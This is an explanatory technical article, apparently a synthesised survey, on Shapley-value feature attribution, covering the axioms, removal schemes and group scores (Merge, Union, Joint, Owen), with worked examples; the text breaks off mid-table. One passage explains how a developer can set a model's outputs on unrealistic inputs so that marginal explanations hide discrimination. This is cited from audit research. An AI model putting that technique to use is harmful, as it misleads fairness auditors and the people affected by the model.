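# Shapley scores for groups of features: definitions, cost, approximation and validation

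## What a Shapley score is, and why single features are not enough

A Shapley score credits one input feature of a predictive model with a share of a single prediction. The features might be the age and income of a loan applicant, the words of a sentence or the patches of an image. To compute the score, we run the model on many versions of the same input, each with some features removed, and average how much the output changes when the feature is added back. The averaging rule comes from cooperative game theory, where economists use it to divide a joint profit among partners. Researchers have since extended it to pairs and larger groups of features, because a model's output often depends on combinations that one score per feature cannot describe.

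### Changing one feature at a time

The simplest way to measure a feature's influence is to change that feature, hold the rest fixed and watch the output. Datta, Sen and Zick's 2016 paper on the QII framework, *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, gives a small example where this fails. A classifier outputs yes only for people who are old and have a high income. For a young person with a low income, changing the age to "old" leaves the answer at no because the income is still low, and raising the income leaves it at no because the person is still young. By this measure neither feature has any influence on the answer, although changing both would reverse it.

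Datta and colleagues found this on real data too. They trained a classifier on the Adult dataset of census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then measured the influence of each feature separately for 19,537 people. For more than half of them, no single feature had any influence. This is partly because the classifier outputs only yes or no, and a small effect doesn't change that output. A model with a graded output would produce fewer exact zeros. Still, a person who asked why this classifier had put them in the low-income class would, more often than not, have received no explanation from these measurements.

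Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, had already made the same complaint with the expression "1 OR 1". Masking either value alone leaves the result at 1, so both values look irrelevant. The refused applicant is the same case, because being young is enough for a refusal, and so is a low income.

QII deals with the problem by changing features together. It starts from a quantity of interest, which can be any number that summarises the model's behaviour, such as the probability of a yes for one person or the gap in approval rates between two groups. Unary QII is the drop in that quantity when a random draw from a feature's own distribution replaces the feature's value. Set QII is the drop when jointly drawn random values replace the values of a set of features. Marginal QII is the further drop when one more feature joins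 the set, which equals the difference between two Set QIIs. For the refused applicant, age and income each have a Unary QII of zero, the pair has a positive Set QII, and income has a positive Marginal QII once age is random.

The random draws also separate the effects of correlated features. In another example from the paper, a moving company's hiring model approves 20% of women. Randomising the gender field does not change that rate, while randomising weight-lifting ability raises it, so the model relies on lifting ability even though gender correlates with the outcome.

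A feature's Marginal QII depends on which other features have already been randomized, so giving it a single score requires averaging over the possible sets of those features. Datta and colleagues chose the Shapley value as that average. They calculated that 37,000 samples were enough to keep an estimate within 0.01 of the true value with 95% probability. With that many samples, the Shapley computation for individual outcomes took 6.85 seconds for logistic regression, 7.78 for a decision tree and 9.30 for a decision forest. It took 2,522 seconds for a kernel support vector machine, which is slow to evaluate.

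### The game and the formula

In game-theoretic terms, a player is a unit that receives credit, such as a feature, a word, an image patch, or a group of these treated as one. A coalition is a subset S of the players that stays in the input while the rest are removed. The value function v(S) is the model's output, or a number derived from it, when only the players in S are present. Usually the output for the empty input is subtracted, so that v(∅) = 0. Computing v(S) requires a replacement for each missing feature (QII uses random draws), and every score depends on the choice of replacement. The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

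Now put the n players in a random order and add them to the input one at a time. Each player changes the output by some amount on arrival, and the Shapley value is the average of that amount over all n! orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\Big]$$

Here P is the set of players before i in the order π. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

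Many orders put the same players ahead of i, so the sum contains a lot of repetition. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the counting argument. If S is the set of players ahead of i, one can arrange its members in |S|! ways and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. Collecting the equal terms gives the subset form:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big]$$

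A coalition's weight is the probability of drawing it by first choosing a size from 0 to n − 1, with every size equally likely, and then choosing a coalition of that size at random. With three features, the empty coalition and the coalition of both other features each have weight 1/3, while the two coalitions of one other feature each have weight 1/6. The closely related Banzhaf value uses a weight of 1/4 for all four.

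### What the four axioms ask of an explanation

Shapley derived these weights by listing properties that a fair division should have and proving that exactly one formula satisfies them all.

Efficiency requires the scores to add up to v(N), the value with every feature present, so they account for the whole difference between the prediction and the empty-input baseline. Symmetry gives equal scores to two features that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them. The null player (or "dummy") axiom gives a score of zero to a feature that never changes the output. Additivity requires that if v is the sum of two value functions, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under the two. A model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees can therefore be explained one tree at a time. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) gives a version for datasets, where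 v measures a model's goodness of fit. In this version, when two datasets are pooled, a feature's value on the pooled data equals the sum of its values on the two datasets.

Of the four, additivity is the disputed one. Datta and colleagues think it makes little intuitive sense for explanations, since it implies that multiplying the quantity of interest by a constant multiplies every influence by the same constant. That objection seems weak, because if a model's output changes from dollars to cents, one would want the scores to grow a hundredfold, and efficiency already requires their total to do so. The dispute does not affect the scores. Datta and colleagues replace additivity with monotonicity, which requires a feature that contributes more to every coalition in one game than in another to score higher in that game, and only the same formula satisfies symmetry, efficiency and monotonicity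 together. Lundberg and Lee (2017) rely on a similar property, which they call consistency, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced the widely used SHAP method.

None of these axioms requires the scores to show which features work together. Efficiency makes this harder to see, because when two features produce an amount only jointly, the formula must still divide it among individual features.

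### Three features, total score 11

A small example makes the handing-out visible. Suppose a model has three features. Feature 1 alone adds 2 to the output. Features 1 and 2 together add 6 more. All three together add another 3. Nothing else has any effect, which fixes the value of all eight coalitions:

| Coalition S | v(S) | Möbius coefficient m(S) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ∅ | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 2 | 2 |
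| {2} | 0 | 0 |
| {3} | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2} | 8 | 6 |
| {1,3} | 2 | 0 |
| {2,3} | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2,3} | 11 | 3 |

The right-hand column contains the Möbius coefficients. The coefficient of a set is the part of v that appears only when all its members are present, so one finds it by taking the value of the set and subtracting the coefficients of all smaller sets inside it:

$$m(S) = v(S)-\sum_{T\subsetneq S} m(T) = \sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

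For the full set, this gives 11 − 2 − 6 = 3. Conversely, v(S) is the sum of the coefficients of all subsets of S, so each column can be computed from the other. Game theorists call these coefficients Harsanyi dividends, and *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (Kępczyński and Skibski, 2025) uses that term.

The Shapley values split each coefficient equally among the features in its set. Feature 1 gets all of its own 2, half of the 6 and a third of the 3, which makes 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. Feature 2 gets 3 + 1 = 4, and feature 3 gets 1. The total is 11, as efficiency requires.

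The order form gives the same scores. In the order 1, 2, 3, the features add 2, 6 and 3. In the order 3, 2, 1, they add 0, 0 and 11, and feature 1 adds the full 11 because it comes last. Over all six orders, the contributions total 36 for feature 1, 24 for feature 2 and 6 for feature 3, and dividing by six gives 6, 4 and 1. The Banzhaf values are 5.75, 3.75 and 0.75, which sum to 10.25 instead of 11, so the Banzhaf value violates efficiency.

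Štrumbelj and Kononenko justify equal shares by arguing that the members of a set are equally responsible for an interaction, since it would not exist without all of them. The axioms also require equal shares. For example, suppose a game is worth 6 when features 1 and 2 are both present and 0 otherwise. Feature 3 is a null player and gets nothing. Features 1 and 2 are interchangeable and must get the same score, and the scores must total 6, so each gets 3. Every game is a sum of simple games like this, one per Möbius coefficient, so by additivity its scores are the sums of the scores in those games. This argument is also the standard proof that the Shapley value is unique.

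Coefficients can be negative. For "1 OR 1", Štrumbelj and Kononenko treat an unknown value as equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the expected result is 3/4 when both values are unknown. Knowing either value, or both, raises it to 1. Each value alone therefore has a coefficient of 1/4, and the pair has −1/4, which removes the double counting. Splitting the pair's coefficient equally gives each value 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8, whereas the one-at-a-time test gave each value 0.

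In QII, the set S contains the features that are replaced, whereas in v(S) above it contains the features that are kept. The Shapley values are the same either way, since adding features in one order is the reverse of replacing them in the opposite order. The Möbius coefficients differ, however, which matters when comparing papers. Under QII's convention, either value of "1 OR 1" alone has a coefficient of 0 and the pair has +1/4. The pair therefore looks synergistic, although it looks redundant under the convention used above.

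### Different models, same scores

The table has seven free numbers and the Shapley values are only three, so something has to get lost. Here are two other games with exactly the same scores of 6, 4 and 1:

| Value of coalition | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running example | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Additive game | 6 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 11 |
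| Overlapping game | 6 | 7 | 4 | 13 | 10 | 5 | 11 |

In the additive game, each feature contributes a fixed amount whichever other features are present. In the overlapping game, features 2 and 3 partly duplicate each other. They are worth 7 and 4 alone but only 5 together, so the pair's coefficient is 5 − (7 + 4) = −6.

A feature's Shapley score does not determine how much the output changes when that feature is removed. Feature 2 has a score of 4 in all three games, but removing it from the full input lowers the output by 4 in the additive game, by 9 in the running example (from 11 to 2), and by 1 in the overlapping game. Even a positive score does not guarantee that the output will fall. Feature 3 has a score of +1 in all three games, yet removing it from the full input of the overlapping game raises the output from 11 to 13.

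Such games also arise in everyday prediction problems. *What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, a tutorial for shapiq, a software library that computes these scores, gives an example with California house prices. For a house near San Francisco with a predicted price of $454,000, longitude and latitude both get positive Shapley values. When the pair gets its own score, longitude keeps a large individual contribution, but nearly all of latitude's contribution moves to the pair. Latitude mattered to this prediction almost entirely because it helped to identify the location.

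Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, tried to measure how common this is. The study labels each entry (one feature in one prediction) by comparing the feature's effect alone with its effect alongside the other features. For instance, the effect can stand alone, or the other features can amplify it, make it redundant or switch it off. Oh looked for pairs of entries with nearly the same SHAP value (same sign, at most 10% apart) in random forests trained on four datasets. Between 45% and 57% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, had different labels. In two wine-quality predictions, alcohol scored 0.170 and 0.175, but its interaction with the other features accounted for 0.008 in the first and 0.078 in the second.

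The percentages need some care because Oh kept only 812 of 3,360 entries, those with a relevant effect and a stable label, and because the labels depend on cut-offs, so two similar entries can get different labels. The insurance model in the same study is more persuasive, since it needs no labels. Smoking by itself greatly raised predicted medical charges. On average, the context added a further $7,198 for smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more and subtracted $8,804 for smokers below 30. The first average comes from only seven people, but a user of the model would want to know that the context's contribution changes sign at a known threshold.

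### Total worth and joint effect

A group score measures the total worth of a set of features, including what its members contribute alone. An interaction score measures only what the members add in combination. Kępczyński and Skibski sort the existing proposals by this distinction and offer a simple test, which is to apply the score to an additive game. A group score should then equal the sum of the members' individual scores, and an interaction score should be zero for any set with two or more members.

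In the last table, features 2 and 3 kept by themselves are worth 5 in both the additive game and the overlapping game. This simple measure of total worth cannot distinguish the games, but the features' interaction is 0 in the additive game and −6 in the overlapping game. In the running example, a group score for features 1 and 2 should include the 2 that feature 1 adds alone, and an interaction score should leave it out. Both kinds of score also need a rule for the 3 that appears only when feature 3 joins, and much of the disagreement among published scores is about how to treat such amounts.

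Much of the literature uses "group value" for both kinds of score, which can mislead readers into thinking that a group with an interaction score of zero is unimportant. In the additive game, features 1 and 2 have an interaction score of zero but produce 10 of the 11 points.

It is also easy to read too much into an interaction score. Oh compares two functions of two inputs. The first outputs 1 if either input is high, and it is evaluated with both high. The second outputs 1 only if both inputs are high, and it is evaluated with the first high and the second low. The pairwise interaction is −0.25 in both cases, although in the first either input is enough to produce a 1, and in the second the low input prevents the high one from producing a 1. The single-feature coefficients distinguish the two cases, since they are both +0.25 in the first but +0.25 and −0.25 in the second. It is therefore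 safer to report interactions alongside individual effects than instead of them.

### From Shapley to SHAP and after

Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in a 1953 paper, and it later spread through economic and political models (Hart, 2008). Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied it to individual classifications in 2010, using sampling to avoid going through every subset of features. An earlier version of their approach had retrained the classifier for each subset. In 2016, QII extended the idea to other quantities, such as disparities between groups of people. A year later, Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing explanation methods share one additive form, and that the Shapley values are the only scores of that form with three properties they considered desirable. They named QII and the earlier sampling method among the six, though Sarpong and Commey remark that the SHAP vocabulary has since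 tended to obscure this older work. Interaction scores predate all of these machine-learning methods. Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens published their interaction index, for games in general, in 1999. Versions aimed at machine learning came later, including the Shapley–Taylor index in 2020 and Faith-Shap in 2023, and the shapiq library now computes several of them for any model.

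## Defining the game: features, output and what removing a feature means

A trained model accepts only complete inputs, so anyone computing a Shapley score must first construct the value function v by deciding what counts as a player, which number to take from the model, and what the model receives in place of a missing feature. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, classified 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, what model behaviour they explain and how they summarise the results. The Shapley formula is used only in the summary step, and its axioms don't determine the other choices. Two people who both report "the Shapley values" of a prediction may therefore have computed them for different games.

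### Choosing the players

In tabular data, the players are usually columns. In text they can be tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), words or sentences, and in images they can be pixels or larger patches. Players can also be parts of the model, such as the attention heads of a language model, which pass information between positions in the text. Removing a head means replacing its output while leaving the model's input unchanged.

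Using larger units reduces the number of coalitions to evaluate, but it also changes the scores. In the running example, features 1, 2 and 3 scored 6, 4 and 1. Suppose feature 2 is a word, and we split it into two tokens that have an effect only when both are present. The 6 that features 1 and 2 shared is now divided among three players, and the 3 that all the features shared is divided among four. Dividing each amount equally gives scores of 4.75 for feature 1, 2.75 for each token and 0.75 for feature 3. The word's total rises from 4 to 5.5, although the model has not changed. This is why Sarpong and Commey warn against comparing scores for pixels, tokens or words across studies that do not state how they grouped them.

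### Choosing the output

*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) points out that one logistic regression model has three outputs to explain: the log-odds (or logit), the probability, and the final yes or no. The choice matters most for interactions. Suppose the log-odds are −4 with two features missing, and each feature adds 2. The effects add up on this scale, so the interaction is zero. The probabilities are 1.8% with neither feature, 11.9% with either one and 50% with both. Together the features raise the probability by 48.2 percentage points, of which 28 come from their interaction. If the final output is yes at a probability of 50% or above, it changes only when both features are present, so the whole effect is interaction. Each feature gets half the total on all three scales, so the single-feature scores don't show this difference.

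Some methods in Covert and colleagues' list explain the model's loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. A feature that pushes the model towards the wrong class raises that class's probability but makes the loss worse.

If the output is generated text, it has to be converted to a number to define v(S). A common choice is the log-probability the model assigns to its original answer given the shortened prompt. This is a sum over the answer's tokens, so additivity lets us score each token separately and add the results. One drawback is that the log-probability can fall even when the shortened prompt leads the model to an equally good answer in different words.

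### Ways to remove a feature

Write $x_S$ for the values of the kept features and $X$ for a random row of data. The simplest scheme fills each gap from a fixed baseline input $b$, such as zeros, column averages or a blurred version of the image:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,b_{N\setminus S})$$

The same formula applies when a special symbol, called a mask token, replaces each missing word. This works best for models trained with that symbol.

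Marginal removal, also called interventional removal, replaces the values of the removed features with values from random rows of the data and averages the outputs. QII's random intervention is an example.

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\,X_{N\setminus S})\big]$$

Conditional removal also averages over random values, but draws them only from cases that match the kept features:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

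If we remove years of work experience as a feature for a 22-year-old loan applicant, marginal removal may replace the applicant's value with 30 years, while conditional removal uses the experience of other 22-year-olds.

The last option is to train a separate model $f_S$ on each subset of features and use its prediction, which takes $2^n$ models for n features:

$$v(S)=f_S(x_S)$$

Papers disagree even on which scheme is standard. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the marginal value function the most common, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says the conditional one has become standard. Both cite Lundberg and Lee, because Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional formula, then approximated it with the marginal one by assuming that features are independent. The two formulas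 are equal for independent features, but when features are correlated, their general-purpose algorithm returns marginal scores even though their definition is conditional.

### A feature and its exact copy

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a two-feature example to show how the schemes differ. A model outputs x1 and ignores x2, but x2 always equals x1 in the data. If each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability and we explain the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0, so the total credit is 1.

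| Coalition S | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ∅ | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 0 | 1 |
| {1,2} | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only for {2}. Under marginal removal, x1 stays random when x2 is known, so the average output stays at 0. Under conditional removal, x1 must be 1 when x2 is 1, so the average output is 1. The marginal scores are 1 and 0, and the conditional scores are one half each. Retraining would also give one half each, since a model trained on x2 alone could produce the same predictions. The Möbius coefficient of the pair is 0 under marginal removal and −1 under conditional removal, so a conditional interaction score would indicate strong redundancy even though the model uses only one feature.

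If we treat the pair as one player, it gets a score of 1 under either scheme, because the pair is the whole input and efficiency gives it all the credit. With several groups, marginal and conditional removal give the same v for every coalition of groups when every group is statistically independent of the others. Grouping correlated features to meet this condition makes the choice between the schemes irrelevant. However, we no longer learn how credit divides inside a group, and the schemes disagree again if any correlation remains between groups.

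The grouping has to come before the computation, because adding up individual scores afterwards gives a different answer. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, prove this for conditional removal by adding a redundant copy of a feature. If we add a copy of feature 2 to the running example, the scores become 7.25 for feature 1, 1.25 for feature 2, 1.25 for its copy and 1.25 for feature 3. The two copies total 2.5, whereas feature 2 scored 4 before. Kumar and colleagues note that two fairness audits of what is effectively the same model could disagree for this reason, if only one of them counts a proxy for a sensitive feature as a separate player. (Owen values, which divide credit among groups first and then within them, avoid the problem.)

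Shapley effects apply the same division to the variance of a model's output across many inputs. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, set $v(S)=\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S])$, the variance that the features in S explain. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that scoring each subset by its gain in predictive accuracy, under squared error, gives the same results. For independent features, a feature's Shapley effect lies between two older measures called Sobol indices. One is the variance the feature explains alone, and the other adds the variance from every interaction it takes part in. Plischke, Rabitti and Borgonovo (2020), in *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis*, use a test function whose third input matters only through an interaction with the first. That interaction accounts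 for 24.4% of the variance, so the third input's Sobol indices are 0 and 24.4%, and its Shapley effect is half the interaction's share, or 12.2%. Dependent features can share credit, as they do under conditional removal. If a model outputs x1, and x1 and x2 are normally distributed with unit variance and correlation ρ, Owen and Prieur get effects of 1 − ρ²/2 for x1 and ρ²/2 for x2. Both effects are one half when x2 is a copy of x1.

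### Credit for features the model never uses

Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether the copied feature, x2, should get any credit. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object to giving it any. They fitted a linear model of diabetes progression to data from 442 patients, and the fitting procedure dropped seven of the ten features. Conditional removal still gave the seven unused features non-zero scores, while a fixed baseline gave them zero. An auditor who saw a non-zero score for a forbidden feature might wrongly conclude that the model used it.

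This doesn't violate the null player axiom because, as Janzing and colleagues explain, the axiom applies to v and not to the model. In the conditional column of the table above, x2 changes v, so it isn't a null player. They argue for marginal removal on causal grounds. An explanation should describe what happens when someone changes the model's inputs, and changing the x1 input leaves the x2 input as it was, however strongly the two features are associated in the world. Under that view, the marginal formula is exactly right, and computing it requires no knowledge of how the features cause one another outside the model.

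Conditional removal is also hard to carry out. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an input that shares no exact feature value with any other row in the data. Conditioning on any one feature then leaves only the input itself, so the first feature in each order gets all the credit and every feature gets the same score. They report that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data makes all ten scores identical. Accepting approximate matches helps, but the scores then depend on how close a match has to be. Other estimators fit an additional model of how the features depend on one another. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that conditional removal can also make exact computation harder for several model types.

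Defenders of conditional removal accept that it credits unused features and consider this useful. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) describes the scores as measuring the information a feature carries. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality without access to body-mass index. Conditional removal still gave the index some credit, because the index correlates with features such as waist circumference. The same effect could expose a lender's model that excludes a sensitive attribute but relies on proxies for it. Chen and colleagues admit, though, that an ordinary correlation analysis could also find proxies.

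Frye and colleagues also compared conditional and marginal scores with scores from retraining. They predicted LSD use from the use of ten other drugs, training 1,024 random forests, one for each subset of the ten features. Feature scores based on the accuracy of these forests agreed with the conditional scores of the single full model but not with its marginal scores. This is good evidence that conditional scores measure how predictive each feature is. It does not answer the question Janzing and colleagues asked, which is about one fixed program.

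### Inputs that never occur

The drawback of marginal removal is that it runs the model on combinations of feature values that could not exist. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset whose third column is the product of the first two. Replacing that column at random almost always breaks this rule, and the model was not trained on inputs that break it. The scores therefore depend partly on how the model extrapolates.

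Frye and colleagues measured how often marginal and conditional removal fail in an outlier-detection task with a known answer. In normal rows, all 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden value. In outliers, the first five were readings of the opposite value. The detector classified every row correctly, so a correct explanation should give those five features the largest scores. Marginal removal failed for about a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, because mixing values from different rows created new outliers. Conditional removal failed far less often, but under ideal conditions, because Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution of the data and did not have to estimate it.

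A dishonest developer can exploit these unrealistic inputs. In the copied-feature example, real inputs always have x1 = x2, so the developer can choose the outputs for (1, −1) and (−1, 1) without affecting any real prediction. Setting them to −3 and 3 gives v({1}) = −1 and v({2}) = 2, and the marginal scores become −1 and 2. Other choices can produce any pair of scores that adds up to 1. The conditional scores remain one half each because they depend only on the model's outputs for real data.

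Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness in 2020. According to Kumar and colleagues, Slack's team built models that discriminate on a protected feature when the input is realistic but behave differently on the artificial inputs that Lundberg and Lee's sampling algorithm generates. The resulting explanations make the models look fair.

Frye and colleagues did something similar with census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data, but the marginal score for sex, averaged over the dataset, fell to zero. The conditional scores of the two models were similar.

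If the fine-tuned network no longer responds to the sex column, zero is the correct answer to Janzing and colleagues' question, but it does not prove that the predictions are unbiased. Zero would be wrong for the models of Slack and colleagues, which do use the protected feature on real inputs. Conditional removal fixes this problem only to the extent that the estimated distribution can be trusted.

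### Proposed settlements

Chen and colleagues propose using marginal removal to explain a particular model and conditional removal to learn about the world from data. Their first test used a logistic regression model of loan defaults. They set each applicant's highest-scoring features to the average, one at a time, and the predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This was almost inevitable, because a feature's marginal score in a linear model is its coefficient times its distance from the average, and setting the feature to the average changes the log-odds by exactly that amount.

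In the second, more informative test, Chen and colleagues took gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal scores. A different fitting method that spreads weight across correlated genes also improved the marginal ranking, so part of the difference came from the model rather than the removal scheme.

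Other proposals change the removal scheme itself. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses a causal graph of the features, and fills in the removed features with the values they would take if someone intervened to set the kept ones. This gives the marginal scores if a hidden common cause explains the correlation between two features, and the conditional scores if the features influence each other in a cycle. However, users rarely know the graph. *RelShap* (2026) keeps marginal removal but uses a classifier to exclude implausible inputs, so the explanation depends on the quality of that classifier. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) reports recent work that replaces the conditional expectation with a different projection. The conditional expectation is an orthogonal projection of the model onto functions of the kept features, and the replacement is an oblique projection that takes the dependence between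 features into account.

Analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) gave the highest clarity ratings to a variant of marginal removal that draws each missing feature independently. This variant also breaks the correlations among the missing features, so it produces unrealistic inputs more often. Clarity is therefore a poor guide to which scheme is right.

Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy of July 2026 recommends marginal scores by default for tabular data, with a discussion of conditional scores when the correlation is structural, for example when one column is a function of another. It does not call any choice best in general. It treats a Shapley value reported without its value function as underdetermined, and proposes a ten-item reporting checklist. The first three items define the question: the model and its output, the definition and grouping of features, and the baseline or reference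 data. The next four describe the method: the removal scheme, how coalitions are sampled, which axioms hold, and the computing budget with its random seeds and uncertainty. The last three are sanity checks, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the known failures that could apply.

Sarpong and Commey also suggest a sequence of checks for when two methods disagree about a prediction. One first confirms that both methods explain the same output for the same features, then compares their removal schemes and baselines, and then measures the approximation error of each. One should report a real disagreement only if all of these match.

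## Scoring a group of features as one unit

Even with the same value function, different methods can give a group of features different scores. In the running example, the pair of features 1 and 2 gets a total score of 10, 9.5 or 6.

### Three totals for one pair

The obvious method is to add the members' Shapley values, which gives 6 + 4 = 10.

Another is to merge the pair into a single player and compute that player's Shapley value. Only two players remain. The merged player adds 8 if it arrives first and 11 if it arrives after feature 3, so its score is 9.5. For a group S among n features, with T running over the sets of outside features, the formula is

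$$\phi^{\text{merge}}_S=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-|S|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\Big[v(T\cup S)-v(T)\Big]$$

Kępczyński and Skibski call this the Merge Shapley value and credit it to Marichal and colleagues, who introduced it in 2007 as the generalized Shapley value.

Their own proposal, the Union Shapley value, removes the members one at a time and adds up the Shapley value that each has just before it leaves. Feature 1 has a score of 6 in the full game. Once it has gone, features 2 and 3 are worth nothing, so feature 2 adds 0 and the total is 6. If feature 2 leaves first, it adds 4, and feature 1 then has a score of 2, which again makes 6. The order never matters, and the total has a simple form in terms of the Möbius coefficients:

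$$\phi^{\text{union}}_S=\sum_{T\,:\,T\cap S\neq\emptyset}\frac{m(T)}{|T|}$$

The other two methods also share out the Möbius coefficients, but in different proportions:

| Coefficient | Sum | Merged | Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (feature 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 (features 1 and 2) | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 (all features) | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Total for {1,2} | 10 | 9.5 | 6 |

Suppose a coefficient belongs to a set of t features, q of which are in the group. Summing the members' Shapley scores gives the group q/t of the coefficient, since each member's share is 1/t. Merging the members into one player gives the group 1/(t − q + 1), since it then splits the coefficient equally with the t − q features outside the group. The Union value gives the group 1/t, however many of its members are in the set. If all coefficients are positive, merging never raises a group's score above the sum, and it lowers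 the score when several members share a coefficient with a feature outside the group.

### Members that need each other, and members that replace each other

Kępczyński and Skibski argue for the Union value with a four-player game. A and B together produce 1, C and D together produce another 1, and nothing else has any value. Every player has a Shapley value of 1/2, so the sum is 1 for both {A,B} and {A,C}. Merging each pair into a single player also gives both pairs a score of 1. The pair {A,B} adds 1 to every coalition, while {A,C} adds 0 to the empty coalition, 1 if only one of B and D is present and 2 if both are, which averages to 1. The Union value gives {A,C} 1 but {A,B} only 1/2, because B adds nothing once A has been removed.

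They conclude that {A,C} is the more important pair, since removing it destroys both units of value. That is right if we want to know which pair's removal loses the most value. If we want to know which pair to keep, the ranking reverses, because {A,B} by itself is worth 1 and {A,C} is worth 0. The merged score averages over both situations, and in this game the opposite differences cancel, so the two pairs get the same score.

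For networks, the natural question is what happens when nodes are removed, for example when deciding which computers to protect from attack. *Group Vitality Indices* (Kucharczuk and Skibski, 2026) studies measures that score a node by how much some property of the whole network falls when the node is removed. It proves that exactly one extension to groups keeps this form, and that this extension is always the Union Shapley value of a suitable game. If the property is the number of links, the group score counts each link that touches the group once, whereas adding up the members' scores counts links between members twice.

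Model features need more care because they often duplicate each other. In the overlapping game from the first section, features 2 and 3 together add 5, whether or not feature 1 is present. The sum and the merged score are both 5, but the Union score is 8. It counts feature 2's score of 4, then removes feature 2, and feature 3 also scores 4 without its partial duplicate. For two exact copies under conditional removal, the Union score is 1.5, although the whole prediction is worth only 1. The Union value therefore gives less credit to members that need each other and more to members that can replace each other.

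A Union score also measures the fall in what game theorists call the potential when the group is removed, not an amount of output. The potential is the average of v over all coalitions of each size, divided by that size and summed over the sizes. In the running example, the potential of all three features is 2/3 + 5/3 + 11/3 = 6, so their Union score is 6, not 11. The merged score seems the better default for crediting a prediction to groups of features, because it is in the units of the output and a group that adds the same amount to every coalition gets exactly that amount.

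### Joint Shapley values

Harris, Pymar and Rowat (2021), in *Joint Shapley Values*, score all sets of up to k features at once and require these scores together to add up to v(N). Features still arrive in random order, but they can now arrive in sets of up to k. The score of a set T is

$$\phi^{J}_T=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus T}q_{|S|}\Big[v(S\cup T)-v(S)\Big]$$

where the weights q depend only on the size of S, the number of features and k. With three features and k = 2, the weights are 1/6, 1/18 and 5/18 for coalitions of zero, one and two features. The pair {1,2} in the running example then scores 8/6 + 11/18 ≈ 1.94, while feature 1 by itself scores 3.94.

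A pair has fewer coalitions left to join than a single feature, so its weights add up to less. Its lower score therefore doesn't mean that feature 2 does harm. In the additive game, both features always help, but the pair still scores 2.22 while feature 1 alone scores 3.33. These scores are comparable only between sets of the same size, and they fail the additive-game test for a group score.

The method's null axiom distinguishes it. Shapley's version applies to single features, but the joint version gives zero to a *set* that adds nothing to any coalition of the other features, whatever its members do separately. Harris and colleagues illustrate this with a model that outputs x1 + x2 on data where x2 = 1 − x1. The sum is always 1, so the pair scores 0, while each feature has an average absolute score of 0.122. An interaction score is instead negative for a pair whose members each help alone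 but add nothing together. The merged score also satisfies the joint null axiom, but it does not divide v(N) among all the sets.

The scores take a lot of computation, because the number of terms grows as fast as 3ⁿ if k is large. Harris and colleagues recommend choosing k to balance insight against computing time. In their application to film reviews, even pairs are informative, since "disappointed" and the combination of "won't" and "disappointed" get separate scores.

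### The Owen value: groups first, then members

A merged score does not show which members earned it. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, divides the credit among groups and then divides each group's credit among its members. It is an average over orders, like the Shapley value, but only over those in which the members of each group arrive one directly after another. If features 1 and 2 form a group and feature 3 stands alone, four of the six orders qualify:

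| Order | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds | Feature 3 adds |
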